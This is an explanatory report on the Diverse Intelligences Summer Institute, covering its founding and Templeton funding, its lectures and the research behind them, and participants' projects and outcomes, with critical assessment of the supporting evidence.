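# The Diverse Intelligences Summer Institute: what it teaches, how it trains researchers and what has come of it

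## Why the institute was founded, 2016 to 2018

The Diverse Intelligences Summer Institute (DISI) is a yearly residential programme of about three weeks for people early in their careers who study minds of any kind, including those of animals, humans, machines and groups. Most participants are fellows, who are academic or industry researchers, usually graduate students, postdoctoral researchers or new faculty. A handful are storytellers, who work in an art or in public communication. DISI's *Join Our Community* (2026) lists biology, anthropology, artificial intelligence and philosophy among the fellows' fields, and dance, theatre, writing and podcasting among the storytellers'. Participants attend lectures together and work in teams on projects they devise themselves.

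Erica Cartmill and Jacob Foster launched DISI in 2018, when both taught at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). Cartmill is an anthropologist and developmental psychologist whose research includes how great apes tease each other. Foster trained in statistical physics and became a computational sociologist who uses large collections of scientific papers to study how science works. By the time UBC posted the call for applications in *Announcing the 2025 Diverse Intelligences Summer Institute*, both had moved to Indiana University and were still directing the institute, with the cognitive scientist Kensy Cooperrider as an associate director.

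### The foundation and its first grants

The Templeton World Charity Foundation (TWCF) paid for DISI's pilot and its expansion. Sir John Templeton, who made his fortune in mutual funds, founded TWCF in 1996, according to the foundation's *Transforming lives across the world*. The John Templeton Foundation (JTF), a separate charity, made its own grant only later. Templeton had created JTF in 1987, according to *Died* (2015), Christianity Today's obituary of his son.

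In 2016 the Templeton World Charity Foundation (TWCF) launched the Diverse Intelligences initiative, which funds research on intelligence wherever it occurs. It became the foundation's largest investment in a single area, with more than 100 grants, according to TWCF's *Diverse Intelligences Research Hub Application Guidance Document*. The initiative's mission was to map intelligence in the natural world, nourish human intelligence (including moral and spiritual intelligence), and encourage good uses of artificial intelligence, according to TWCF's *What are Diverse Intelligences?* (2021).

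Foster described how the institute grew out of this in a 2020 episode of Stories of Impact, a podcast that TWCF pays for. He and Andrew Serazin had been Rhodes scholars together at Oxford and were close friends. When Serazin became president of TWCF, he asked people he knew what the foundation might fund, and diverse intelligences soon emerged as a promising theme. In the foundation's transcript, *Diverse Intelligences Summer Institute with Dr. Erica Cartmill, Dr. Jacob Foster*, Foster recalls pressing the foundation from the first meeting to reach young people, and proposing a summer institute to do so. Foster therefore advised TWCF on the theme and went on to direct the training programme within it, and the case for both the institute and the initiative comes largely from the same small group of people.

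The pilot ran for two weeks at the University of St Andrews in Scotland, from 29 July to 12 August 2018. TWCF gave $233,342 for it, and Foster directed the grant, according to Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Diverse Intelligences Summer Institute*. The questions in the grant's description included what nobody had yet thought to ask about diverse intelligences. Meredith (2018) posted the call for applications on the site of the American Association of Biological Anthropologists. The call offered full funding to 40 to 45 participants and sought only graduate students and postdocs who wanted "to take intellectual risks". The next year's call, in ECOM's *The Diverse Intelligences Summer Institute (DISI) 2019*, added a track for storytellers.

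TWCF's second grant, of $2,660,958, was more than eleven times the size of the first. It began on 1 December 2018, less than four months after the pilot closed, and ran for three years. Projects that began at the pilot had hardly had time to be published, so the foundation must have relied on something other than research results, presumably its impression of the event and its belief in the idea.

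The new grant paid for more than a summer school. As Olyrod, in *Building a Community of Practice in Diverse Intelligences*, lays out the plan, it had four activities:

- DISI itself, with 40 academics and 5 storytellers each year from 2019 to 2021. The plan spoke of month-long editions, and the directors undertook to measure the results every year.
- The Diverse Intelligences Summit, a meeting of a few days, overlapping with DISI, at which researchers with TWCF grants would report on their work and look for collaborators.
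- Synthesis Prizes, to encourage work that joined disciplines.
- A study of the new field itself. The team would use computer-readable publication records to map how its disciplines connect and change, and would also look at the effects of TWCF's own funding.

### Three themes

The 2018 call divided the subject into three themes, which closely match the parts of the initiative's mission and which DISI still used in 2025. Templeton World Charity Foundation's *A World Alive with Brilliance* describes research the foundation funded elsewhere in the initiative, which gives an idea of the questions that belong under each theme.

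*Recognising intelligences* covers living minds other than human ones. Madeleine Beekman of the University of Sydney asked how decision-making in plants and slime moulds, which have no brains, compares with that in animals.

*Shaping human intelligences* concerns how development, culture and technology change what people can do. Andrew Meltzoff, a developmental psychologist at the University of Washington, wanted to know how childhood experience shapes values, and whether adults can foster altruism in children.

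*Programming intelligences* covers artificial intelligence and its social and philosophical implications. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong proposed an algorithm that collects the moral judgements of many people, which raises the question of whether someone could use it to correct judgements distorted by ignorance or bias.

### The directors' argument

The case for DISI starts with how universities divide up the study of minds. Neuroscientists, philosophers, biologists, computer scientists and anthropologists all work on intelligence but rarely have opportunities to work together, according to Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Diverse Intelligences*. An example Cartmill gave in the 2020 interview suggests what they may miss as a result. A honeybee that has found food performs a "waggle dance", which directs other bees to it. Cartmill said people have long remarked that if chimpanzees did this,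 we would credit them with language, but because bees do it, we describe it in quite different terms. Specialists who read only about their own animal are unlikely to notice this double standard.

Foster's example came from two talks at DISI. Elinor Ochs, a linguistic anthropologist, spoke about narrative, and David Krakauer, president of the Santa Fe Institute, gave a technical talk on evolution and learning. Krakauer's account of what models do for an intelligent system turned out, in the discussion afterwards, to closely match Ochs's account of what stories do for people.

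In the directors' view, graduate school does not prepare anyone for that sort of conversation. Cartmill described it as training in "one discipline, in one theoretical canon, in one set of skills". She granted that this helps people make small additions to an established body of knowledge, but it serves them less well when a question requires several bodies of knowledge at once. Foster also blamed incentives. He argued that academic life pushes people to overstate what they understand and to avoid questions that would expose their ignorance, and a biologist who wants to learn from a philosopher has to ask such questions.

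The institute began with young researchers because, Foster said, senior scholars have the freedom to ask big questions but "maybe more of them have lost ...". Grants to senior scholars pay for projects on the theme, but reaching people at the start of a career might change what they work on for decades. Cooperrider added that these researchers would carry the community's spirit forward as they trained their own students.

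For these reasons, DISI offers what Cartmill called "a training in asking questions and collaborating interdisciplinarily" instead of teaching a method. In Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Diverse Intelligences Summer Institute with Dr. Andrew Serazin, Dr. Erica Cartmill*, where she said this, she also described the community as people who are already accomplished in their own disciplines. DISI aims to widen specialists' range without requiring them to give up their specialism.

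### How risky is it to cross disciplines?

The directors supported these claims with experience and conviction, not data. But their argument assumes that unconventional work across fields is valuable and that an ordinary academic career discourages it, and researchers have studied both assumptions independently of DISI.

Foster had worked on a version of this question before DISI existed. *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies* (Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans, 2013), which appeared in its final form in the *American Sociological Review* in 2015, analysed 6,455,756 abstracts from MEDLINE, the US National Library of Medicine's database of biomedical papers. The library tags papers with the chemicals they discuss. Foster and his colleagues used these tags to build a network in which each chemical is a point, and a line joins two chemicals once a paper has discussed both. The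 chemicals fall into clusters that roughly correspond to subfields.

Every link in a new paper then belongs to one of five types. A "jump" involves a chemical that nobody had studied before. A new link between known chemicals is a "consolidation" if both are in the same cluster and a "bridge" if they are in different ones. The other two types are repeats of old links, either within a cluster or between clusters.

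Repeats made up 85.8% of all links between 1983 and 2008. The proportions barely changed, although the number of untried links for every known one grew from 22 to 188. Scientists were not pursuing new opportunities as fast as they appeared.

Papers that only repeated old links received 8.38 citations on average, papers with a new link 11.00, and papers with a new chemical 12.90. These averages cover only projects that succeeded. Failed projects leave no abstract behind, so Foster and colleagues could not observe how often risky work fails. Instead, they calculated how often it would have to succeed to match the expected citations of safe work. Because 8.38 is 76% of 11.00, a scientist who cares only about expected citations should try for a new link only if such projects reach publication at least 76% as often as safe ones. For a new chemical, the threshold is 65%. Foster and colleagues thought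 risky projects were unlikely to succeed that often. In PsyPost's *Pressure to publish or perish may discourage innovative research UCLA study suggests* (2015), Foster called innovative research "a gamble whose payoff, on average, does not justify the risk". Some scientists take the risk anyway, plausibly because they hope for greatness. Winners of 137 prizes in biomedicine and chemistry had used the riskier strategies more than typical authors had.

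This is good evidence that novelty is rare and that it earns more attention when it succeeds. The evidence that the rewards don't make up for the risk on average is weaker, since it depends on a guess about failures that nobody counted. Novel work also isn't always interdisciplinary. The closest thing in the data to work across fields is the new bridge, but the most cited papers, and those by prize-winners, stood out mainly for new chemicals and for new links *inside* a cluster. So the paper supports DISI's premise about risk better than it supports Cartmill's belief that the most transformative ideas are interdisciplinary.

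*Prominent but Less Productive*, a study by Leahey, Beckman and Stanko, examines interdisciplinary research using data on almost 900 scientists at research centres and their 32,000 articles. Its measure of interdisciplinarity gives more weight to combining distant fields than neighbouring ones. Scientists who did more interdisciplinary work published fewer papers, but their papers received more citations.

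Leahey (2017), in *Interdisciplinary research may lead to increased visibility but also depresses scholarly productivity*, places the largest hurdle in planning, coordinating and carrying out the research, rather than in winning over journal reviewers who distrust work from outside their field. Researchers have to learn new concepts and techniques, and they struggle to understand each other. An institute like DISI could plausibly reduce these problems by giving researchers practice in talking across disciplines, although Leahey and colleagues did not test any training.

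Other evidence bears on people at the start of a career, and much of it is discouraging:

- *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) reports that applicants who try to change discipline already face a penalty at admission to a PhD. Those who get in are less likely to graduate than other students and no more likely to achieve exceptional impact. The penalty shrinks by roughly three quarters when a recommender publishes in the target discipline, though the evidence for that is only suggestive.
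- *Interdisciplinary PhDs face barriers to top university placement within their disciplines* (2025) examines the training and first posts of 32,977 faculty members at 355 US universities, with the result that its title states. Everyone in that sample did find a faculty job, so the figures cannot show how many interdisciplinary PhDs never got one.
- *Navigating interdisciplinary coastal research in the UK* points the other way. Most early-career researchers in its survey thought interdisciplinary work had helped their careers, but they had volunteered to take part. The same article cites a study by Millar in which graduates with interdisciplinary dissertations were more successful in securing academic posts and published more.

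Foster may still be right that the young are easier to reach, but the pivot study found that even researchers just entering the profession are penalized for changing direction. DISI avoids the worst of this by taking people who already have a discipline and asking for three weeks of their time. They face more risk afterwards if they pursue the interests they acquired there.

Foster's co-author James Evans drew a different lesson from their joint findings. He argued in UChicago Medicine's *Scientific research is conservative but could be accelerated, analysis finds* that institutions would have to reward groups, or fund individual scientists independently of any one project, to get more risky research. Those changes would alter scientists' incentives, whereas a summer institute mostly changes the scientists themselves. The Synthesis Prizes were a small step toward what Evans proposed, but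 a foundation that awards prizes does not make universities' hiring decisions.

### Is "intelligence" one subject?

A sceptic could accept that cross-disciplinary work deserves support and still doubt that the study of diverse intelligences is a coherent subject. Slime moulds, toddlers, bee colonies and computer programs may have very little in common, in which case calling them all "intelligent" would not give the researchers who study them a shared problem.

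The directors do not offer a definition. When the 2020 interviewer asked whether a working one existed, Cooperrider answered, "I would say no." He said that learning, adaptability and flexibility come up often, but he would not want to define the subject by any of them. Cartmill defended the plural "intelligences" on the grounds that the singular is tied to the troubled history of IQ testing, and that people who see the "s" know from the outset not to expect a single thing. Foster, more ambitiously, saw researchers gathering a much wider range of cases while looking for concepts, and eventually mathematics, abstract enough to cover all of them. On that view, the field might arrive at a definition at the end of its work.

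The Templeton World Charity Foundation (TWCF) treats the looseness as a strength. In its guidance for research hubs, it credits the acceptance of several schools of thought about intelligence with encouraging humility and collaboration. That seems a fair defence of a community, since people can learn from each other without agreeing on terms. But scientists need to settle on something to measure in both a bee and a computer program before they can compare them.

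Later calls for proposals come closer to meeting the objection. In January 2026, the Global Research Centre for Diverse Intelligences at St Andrews, which was distributing TWCF money, issued its *Small Research Project Grants call guidance*. It gave priority to projects on questions "common to multiple systems", which is roughly the test a sceptic would set. Even the funders still treat the meaning of intelligence as an open question. John Templeton Foundation's *Intelligence*, which describes grants starting in 2026, puts it first in its list of things to find out.

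## What is taught, and by whom, from 2019

The 2019 edition ran from 30 June to 20 July, a week longer than the pilot. The organisers also took more participants, invited alumni back and widened the range of lectures, as they had announced in the call ECOM posted. Despite the second grant's plan for month-long editions, DISI stayed at three weeks. The 2023 edition ran from 25 June to 15 July, and the Society for Mathematical Psychology's *Diverse Intelligences Summer Institute (DISI)* (2024) gives the 2024 dates as 30 June to 20 July.

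The longer stay allowed a gentler pace. DISI's online timetable for 2018 lists 31 lectures and an optional lunchtime talk over two weeks. The fullest day had six one-hour lectures. By 2023, a typical day had two 90-minute lectures.

The storytellers' track, which opened in 2019, soon outgrew the planned five places a year. DISI's wikis, where participants introduced themselves, have profiles of 8 storytellers in 2020, 11 in 2021 and 12 in 2022. Four of the eight on the 2020 page, *Storytellers*, had already attended in 2019. Some alumni came back in a different role. Brenda de Groot, a primatologist and illustrator, was a fellow in 2021 and returned as a storyteller, as she explained on the 2022 wiki. Sofia Forss, who studies curiosity in apes and meerkats, was a fellow in 2021 and is now on the faculty list.

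The storytellers attended the same lectures as everyone else. Oscar Sharp, a filmmaker, was surprised to learn in 2019 that researchers have no agreed definition of intelligence, so he devised his own. In his theory, living things carry compressed models of what they can do in the world, and intelligence measures how well those models work. Sharp admitted on DISI's 2020 wiki that this might sound "hubristic and wildly crackpot", but he had begun to co-write a paper on it.

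### The pandemic editions

In February 2020 the organisers still expected to meet in St Andrews from 28 June to 18 July, with funding from the Templeton World Charity Foundation. The 2020 school did go ahead in some form, since people wrote profiles for its wiki and one participant in 2021 described herself as an alum of 2018 and 2020. It was very probably online, given that summer's travel restrictions, but the organisers did not record the format on the wiki. In the podcast interview released that September, Foster told the foundation that alumni of the two previous schools had met as a group for the first time that year.

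The 2021 edition was online. The call for applications, AAPA's *Funded Summer Fellowship*, announced a virtual programme of lectures, salons, social events and team projects from 27 June to 16 July. Participants then had another week before they showed their projects on 24 July, so the edition lasted four weeks in all, the closest DISI came to the month mentioned in the grant. According to the call, DISI already had more than 120 alumni, or about 40 for each of the first three editions.

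Fellows who met online mostly missed out on each other's company. One wrote on DISI's 2021 wiki that they regretted not meeting over "vegan haggis and beers". But the lectures could still prompt people to make connections across fields. Kayden Stockwell, a doctoral student who researches how people perceive and stigmatise autistic people, saw a parallel with his own work in the introductory lecture on recognising intelligences. He observed that researchers who treat typical human behaviour as the standard may underestimate autistic people for the same reason they may underestimate animals, but added that he was not equating the two.

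### A day at the institute

Favour Borokini, a Nigerian doctoral researcher with a background in technology ethics, attended in 2023. Borokini's *Diverse Intelligences Summer Institute 2023 Reflective Report* describes a typical day as having two ninety-minute lectures, two short breaks and a longer one for lunch. Topics in the first days included the evolution of fox and dog brains, extraterrestrial intelligence, and the use of art to make conservation science visible. Paul Fletcher, a Cambridge neuroscientist who had advised the makers of the video game *Hellblade* on its portrayal of mental illness, spoke about psychosis and shared reality. His lecture led Borokini to think about how Nigerian culture understands and treats psychosis. Participants pitched ideas for projects over two afternoons that week.

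Few participants can have known much about all of these subjects, as the directors intended. Cartmill told the Templeton World Charity Foundation that the lectures come early to "plant these seeds about different kinds of inquiries". Before they form teams, fellows see what other disciplines accept as a reasonable question. The directors also tell everyone at the start that no discipline ranks above another and that it is fine to say you are lost.

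In the University of Washington's *Wait?*, Amelia Lee Doğan, who studies how people interact with computers, describes the later "AI and Nature" edition. The days ran from nine to five, and some lectures were well outside her field. One dealt with P versus NP, the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answer it can quickly check. Another was about dogs that press buttons to communicate, which she knew only from TikTok. Optional seminars let people pursue a subject further.

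Meals also helped faculty and participants mix as equals. Borokini was startled to discover that two people she had chatted with, at dinner and on the way to St Andrews, were faculty members. That kind of equality is hard to arrange at an ordinary conference, where people know who the keynote speakers are.

The institute held salons in the evenings. The pilot had four, on development, knowledge, coordination and culture. At one salon in 2023, the storytellers performed dance, music and literature. Borokini credited them with making everybody less self-conscious and thought the three weeks would have been dreary without them. This probably helps the daytime programme too, since a scientist who has relaxed in front of colleagues may find it easier to ask them a basic question.

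The outings had more varied purposes. In 2018 participants could visit Living Links, a research centre at Edinburgh Zoo where scientists study monkeys in view of the public. A computer scientist who has only read about primate experiments can learn there how hard it is to get a monkey to take part. Beach walks and trips to the botanical garden were mainly a rest. None of the outings was scientific fieldwork, as nobody was collecting data.

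Late one evening in 2023, Antoine Bertin, one of Borokini's project partners, took a group out to listen to bats. They stumbled blindfolded along a river, relying on touch and on a partner to lead them. Borokini found "something sacred" in it. The philosopher Thomas Nagel would probably have doubted that it brought anyone closer to a bat's experience. He argued in *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* (1974) that imagining a bat's life tells us only what it would be like for us to behave as bats do. A blindfolded person loses sight without gaining echolocation. Still, the walk is a memorable way to learn how much one's own thinking depends on vision.

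### Five subjects and the research behind them

The call for 2021 mentioned more than 60 faculty members, and DISI's *Faculty & Staff* now lists more than 130 names, including the directors. The list combines everyone from every edition, so it doesn't show who taught in a given year. But the pilot's timetable gives speakers and titles, and participants have described some later lectures. Together, these sources provide at least one example for each of the institute's main subjects.

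Comparative cognition has been a large part of the teaching from the start. Josep Call, a psychologist at St Andrews, gave a lecture in 2018 called "Inferential Reasoning". His best-known experiment on the subject, in *Inferences About the Location of Food in the Great Apes* (2004), tested whether apes can work out where food is without seeing or hearing it. Call showed 30 chimpanzees, bonobos, gorillas and orangutans two cups, one of which held food. When he shook the full cup, it rattled and the apes tended to choose it. When he shook only the empty cup, which made no sound, the apes as a group favoured the other one. Control tests showed that they were not simply drawn to noise. Call concluded that they understood that food causes the rattle. But an ape could also succeed by avoiding the silent cup without concluding anything about the other, and researchers still disagree about how much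 reasoning the task requires.

The 2023 lecture on foxes and dogs approached animal minds through anatomy. Borokini does not name the speaker, but Erin Hecht of Harvard, who is on the faculty list, has studied both animals. Since 1959 scientists in Siberia have bred one line of foxes for tameness, and they later bred another for aggression. In *Neuromorphological Changes Following Selection for Tameness and Aggression* (2021), Hecht and colleagues compared 30 male fox brains from these two lines and from ordinary farm foxes. The tame foxes' brains had not shrunk, although many biologists believe that domestication shrinks the brain. Both selected lines had more grey matter than the farm foxes, largely in the same regions. So breeding for behaviour can alter a brain within decades, but the size of a region is not enough to tell whether a fox is tame or aggressive.

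In developmental psychology, the University of Washington mentions a lecture on large-scale replications of studies with animals and children. Kelsey Lucca, who is also on the faculty list, led one of the biggest. It repeated a famous experiment by Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom, reported in *Social Evaluation by Preverbal Infants* (2007). Babies watched a character try to climb a hill while one figure helped it up and another pushed it down. When the babies were then offered the two figures, 14 of 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds reached for the helper. This seemed to show that people begin to judge others before they can talk.

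In *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (2025), Lucca and colleagues reported repeating the experiment in 37 laboratories. They tested 1,018 babies and could use the data from 567. In the condition that matched the original, 49.34% chose the helper, about what random choice would produce. A different procedure might still show that infants evaluate others, but anyone who came to DISI hoping to build on the 2007 result, for instance by giving a machine the moral sense of a baby, would need to know about this replication.

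Anthropologists have tended to bring in slower methods. Besides her talk on narrative, Elinor Ochs lectured in 2018 on "Practical Sociological Reasoning on the Spectrum". For *Autism and the Social World* (2004), Ochs, Kremer-Sadlik and colleagues had observed the everyday lives of autistic children with strong language skills. Psychologists usually tested whether such children could grasp what another individual was thinking, whereas Ochs and her colleagues asked how they managed as members of a community. The children were most successful at taking turns in conversation. They had more trouble working out how a situation was likely to unfold, and the most trouble working out what a way of speaking or behaving implies socially. A study like this cannot establish how common the pattern is, but it does show that "social ability" covers several things, which a single score would hide. The same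 could be true of "intelligence".

The computer science in the pilot ranged from how machines might combine logic with learning to how they might affect jobs. Michael Osborne, a machine-learning researcher at Oxford, called one of his two lectures "Artificial Unemployment". He and the economist Carl Frey had written *The Future of Employment* (2013), which estimated how many jobs computers could take over. Experts labelled 70 occupations as automatable or not. Frey and Osborne then trained a statistical model on these labels, using official descriptions of how much dexterity, creativity and social skill each occupation requires, and applied it to 702 occupations. They estimated that 47% of US employment was at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two.

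That number describes what would be technically possible, but newspapers often mistook it for a forecast of unemployment. It also depends heavily on treating each occupation as a unit. In *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (2016), Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn looked instead at the tasks individual workers perform and got 9%. Most of the gap arises because people with the same job title do different tasks.

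The best record of philosophy comes from the Diverse Intelligences Summit, which in earlier years had shared one day with DISI. In 2023 the organisers held the summit straight after the institute and invited institute participants to stay for all of it. Templeton World Charity Foundation's *What Happened at “the one meeting not to miss?”* (2023) recounts that the philosophers Marta Halina and Colin Klein and the neuroethologist Andrew Barron presented their work on how cognition evolved there.

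In their 2023 paper, *Transitions in Cognitive Evolution*, Barron, Halina and Klein argue that a few changes in how information flows through a nervous system each made possible abilities that could not have evolved before. They reject the idea that animals grew steadily cleverer, as if climbing a ladder. They propose five kinds of architecture, starting with the diffuse nerve nets of animals like jellyfish. The second has a central controller, the third has circuits that feed signals back, and the fourth has layers of such circuits. In the fifth, the system can redirect its own flow of information. The argument rests on a reading of existing neuroscience, with no new experiment, and other biologists would draw the lines elsewhere. It offers one answer to the worry that "intelligence" is not a single subject, because researchers can study how information moves through both an octopus and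 a robot, even though the two may have no behaviour in common.

### Many Minds

Most people who might enjoy these lectures will never attend DISI, but they can listen to Many Minds, a podcast on which Cooperrider interviews researchers. It was running by 29 September 2020, when Stories of Impact released its interview with the directors and recommended Many Minds to listeners. Cooperrider recorded an episode with Barron, Halina and Klein in front of the audience at the 2023 Summit, so their argument reached people who were not in St Andrews.

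A podcast can widen a listener's idea of what one might study, as Cartmill wanted the lectures to do, but it cannot give anyone practice in working with a person from another field, which is the part of DISI that takes three weeks. TWCF has also featured the faculty on its own podcast. Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Diverse Intelligences Summer Institute with Dr. Amanda Seed, Dr. Cat Hobaiter* (2022) introduces a partly promotional episode in which six of them discuss their research and what they love about the gathering.

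### Was there enough ethics?

Borokini enjoyed much of the teaching but was troubled by "an absence of emphasis on ethics". In one session, she heard that good technology should be invisible, meaning that people stop noticing it as they use it. She objected that this describes efficient technology, which is not necessarily good. A surveillance system that nobody notices works very well, but its victims would not call it good.

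Two other sessions bothered Borokini or set her thinking. One was a heated discussion of eugenics and research ethics, which centered on whether the public can trust scientists who feel morally bound to avoid certain studies or withhold sensitive findings. The other was about why "high-risk, high-return" research has declined, a subject close to Foster's own work. It dealt mainly with the sciences, and some people pointed out that funders had cut money for the arts, humanities and social sciences because they saw them as low-risk and low-return. Borokini found this ironic, since scholars in those precarious fields face plenty of risk themselves.

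These examples suggest that participants did argue about ethics, but that she missed having a deliberate place for it in the programme. DISI's faculty list includes people who could have taught the subject, such as Seth Lazar, who works on the political philosophy of AI, and Kristin Andrews, who has written on the moral status of animals, though either may have taught only in other years.

Her attitude softened over the weeks as talking with the other participants made her feel warmly towards them and their research. She came to see ethics as "a journey", on which she "discovered unethical twists" in her own perspective, and she believes that people's backgrounds shape what they regard as ethical. But this change in attitude doesn't resolve her original complaint, since a lecture on surveillance was still missing from the schedule.

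Borokini says the organisers constantly asked for feedback and spoke openly about what they had changed since the previous year. She does not describe any reply to her point about ethics.

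## Projects, participants and the evidence of results

Every DISI participant must complete a group project by the last day. In it, they have to use ideas from the lectures, which introduce them to unfamiliar fields. Foster told the Templeton World Charity Foundation that the teams are meant to draw on many disciplines and ask questions that their members could not ask alone.

### From pitch to presentation

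Participants start looking for project partners before they arrive. For the 2018 pilot, the organisers of the Diverse Intelligences Summer Institute set up a wiki with a short description of each participant. They asked everyone to add what they looked forward to, what expertise they could bring to a project group, what they wanted to learn from their peers, and an idea for a joint project in one or two sentences. They also intended participants to keep using the wiki afterwards to develop their collaborations. Later wikis kept much the same questions.

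The philosopher Jonathan Bowen used the 2019 wiki of the Diverse Intelligences Summer Institute to propose a theory of communication based on ecological psychology, which studies perception as part of acting in an environment. He had a starting point but said he could not do the work without someone who knew the literature on animal behaviour. The wiki also listed two researchers he might never have found at a large conference: Tim Sainburg, who studied birdsong, and Amalia Bastos, who worked with crows and parrots.

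Pitches follow in the first week. In 2023 the organisers told everyone to join one or two projects, although Borokini adds that people could unofficially take on more. Teams had about two weeks to do the work between lectures and presented the results on the final day.

Doğan, in her account for the University of Washington, calls the project work a "sprint" and places it towards the end of the institute. She and five other fellows put together "some sort of project that involved fairytales, wolves, and NLP" (natural language processing, the analysis of text by computer). In two weeks a team can sketch a theory, start a review or question the other participants, but it cannot train an animal and usually cannot get an ethics committee to approve an experiment on children.

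### Stories from 2073 and an alien in a bar

Borokini pitched two ideas, and both went ahead. One was a study to explore her fellow participants' aspirations, hopes and fears through story completion, a method with roots in psychology. The researcher gives people a brief opening, called a stem, and they write the rest of the story. Because the story is about a stranger, they can approach a sensitive subject without talking about themselves.

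Many of the stories were funny and wildly imaginative, but a recurring fear was that the sea would have covered St Andrews by 2073. Borokini took this as a sign of how attached everyone had become to the town, and of how attachment to a place can help people care more.

That may be so, but the stories aren't enough to show it. The writers were all staying in a small seaside town, where a flood was easy to imagine whether or not they loved the place. Borokini could have checked by asking some of them to set their stories in a town they had never visited. Still, the method turned up something a questionnaire might well have missed, because few researchers would have thought to ask about St Andrews being under water.

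The other project was a podcast, *A Primatologist, a Cognitive Scientist and a Philosopher Walk into a(n Intergalactic) Bar*. Borokini, Antoine Bertin and Matthew Henderson interviewed six participants, who had to explain their work and the Earth to an ignorant but curious alien from a flying turtle planet. This premise makes researchers explain things they could take for granted with each other, such as what a monkey is and why anyone would study one. The conversations became more reflective than Borokini had expected, moving on to people's relationship with nature and to values such as honesty. For the final presentation, the team edited some of the most insightful passages into an audio trailer, which Borokini later shared with her report.

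### Who comes, and with what ideas

The wikis give a good picture of who DISI attracts, although the people listed on one did not necessarily attend that year. Borokini, for example, has an empty profile on the 2022 wiki but attended in 2023.

Some participants bring a finished plan. Jacy Reese Anthis, a doctoral student in sociology and statistics at the University of Chicago, had already written a book, *The End of Animal Farming*, and co-founded the Sentience Institute, a think tank that studies how people widen their moral concern. The first of two projects he proposed on the Diverse Intelligences Summer Institute's 2022 wiki was to study large language models, the systems behind chatbots, by their behaviour. He compared them to steam engines before the discovery of thermodynamics, which engineers could build without understanding how they worked. Researchers who study animals or societies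 are used to learning about minds they cannot inspect directly, and Anthis wanted to pass their experience on to computer scientists in a short theoretical paper. One of his test cases was theory of mind, the ability to work out what someone else believes.

A language model, unlike a chimpanzee, may have been trained on the test it is taking, along with the right answers. This weakens the comparison with animals, and a team would have had to deal with it. A method that works for animals may need a good deal of changing for models.

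Anthis's second idea was to speculate in a disciplined way about a society of digital minds. The rule of one person, one vote makes little sense if a voter can make a thousand copies of themselves before the election. He also wondered whether the main theories of rational choice would fail among agents who could read each other's source code. He suggested publishing the result on the Sentience Institute's website and hoped that a storyteller might help people picture such a world.

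Other fellows came with a question but no particular plan. In 2019 Romi Banerjee, a research associate at the Indian Statistical Institute in Kolkata, wanted to know how infants represent thoughts and form expectations before they can speak, and whether the answer could help engineers design machines that truly understand. Banerjee later returned to DISI as an alum, and by then was an assistant professor of computer science at the Indian Institute of Technology Jodhpur, according to that year's DISI wiki.

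Kelsey Lucca, who later led the 37-laboratory replication with babies, was on the same 2019 list as Banerjee. She was then a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Washington, and for her doctorate she had studied the link between curiosity and learning in infants, bonobos and chimpanzees. Her knowledge would have been useful to someone hoping to build a machine using ideas from infant learning. But Lucca was already comparing species before she arrived, and this evidence does not show that the institute led to either her replication or Banerjee's post.

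Alina Arseniev-Koehler, also on the 2019 list, was a doctoral student in sociology at UCLA, where Foster taught sociology. She used word embeddings to study cultural meanings. A word embedding is a word's position in a mathematical space, which a computer calculates from the words that tend to appear around it. Words used in similar ways end up close together, so a sociologist can measure, for example, whether writers associate an occupation more with men or with women.

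At the 2019 institute, Robert Long, a philosophy student at New York University, wanted to find out whether a single definition of intelligence could serve all the fields that study it. Wiktor Rorot, a master's student in Warsaw, offered to translate between people who use the same words for different things. Judit Mokos, a biologist in Budapest who studied human cooperation, still wanted to "save the world" and was looking forward to the conversations and the puffins.

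Melanie Challenger, a storyteller at DISI, is a writer on environmental philosophy and a member of the Nuffield Council on Bioethics. She wrote on the institute's 2020 wiki that she was working on a virtual-reality theatre piece about the intelligence of other animals and planning a book on intelligence "from amoeba to AI". She was looking for collaborators and for researchers whose work she could feature. Her book *How to Be Animal* was already due to come out in 2021, so it should not be counted as a result of DISI.

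Brenda de Groot returned as a storyteller in 2022 with plans for both academic and artistic work, according to DISI's storytellers' page for that year. She proposed an academic paper on sentientism, the view that any being able to feel deserves moral consideration, whatever its species. She thought that many scholars held this view but that nobody had published a paper explicitly calling for it as a foundation for morality, and she hoped to recruit prominent scholars as co-authors. She also planned illustrations based on the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's idea of the *Umwelt*, the world as a particular animal perceives it.

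### What came out of it

The artworks have the most direct connection to DISI, because their makers state the connection themselves. They include Borokini's podcast and a piece of music with an accompanying short story, which Sara Niksic, a marine biologist and musician, was creating as her 2022 project. She asked participants for recordings, especially of other species, and invited each to send a one-sentence question for the story about the most intriguing part of their work.

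Oscar Sharp's theory of intelligence, "The Model Model", grew out of the 2019 edition. Sharp said that it had dramatically altered his worldview. He and Pete Worden planned to write a paper about it.

Published research is harder to trace. In April 2023, eight researchers published a position paper that could almost serve as a manifesto for Foster's hope of finding concepts abstract enough for every kind of mind. Falandays, Kaaronen and colleagues (2023), in *All intelligence is collective intelligence*, reject the usual view that individuals have intelligence and that groups sometimes have a special sort of it as well. They argue that intelligence always comes from parts interacting. They list what a system needs:

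- a group of individuals;
- some way for them to interact;
- self-organisation, meaning that the interactions produce order without anyone directing them;
- behaviour, as a result, that is adaptive for the group.

Ant colonies easily meet the paper's conditions. So do locust swarms, even though the locusts may move together because each is trying to eat the one in front and escape the one behind. The paper then applies the same description to the cells of a body, brains, small groups of people, cultures and evolution. If the description fits all of these, that raises the question of what is left to call individual intelligence. The paper's answer is that a human brain is a collective whose parts have become exceptionally dependent on each other.

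A critic could accept all the examples and still dispute the conclusion. A chess player's skill depends on billions of neurons, but it is still useful to talk about the player, and a coach has to teach the player rather than individual neurons. Falandays and colleagues also set aside the problem of defining intelligence and suppose, for the moment, that "we know it when we see it". This assumption is awkward because the paper extends the term to evolution, where many people do not see intelligence. The paper does, however, offer biologists, psychologists and anthropologists a common set of mechanisms to look for.

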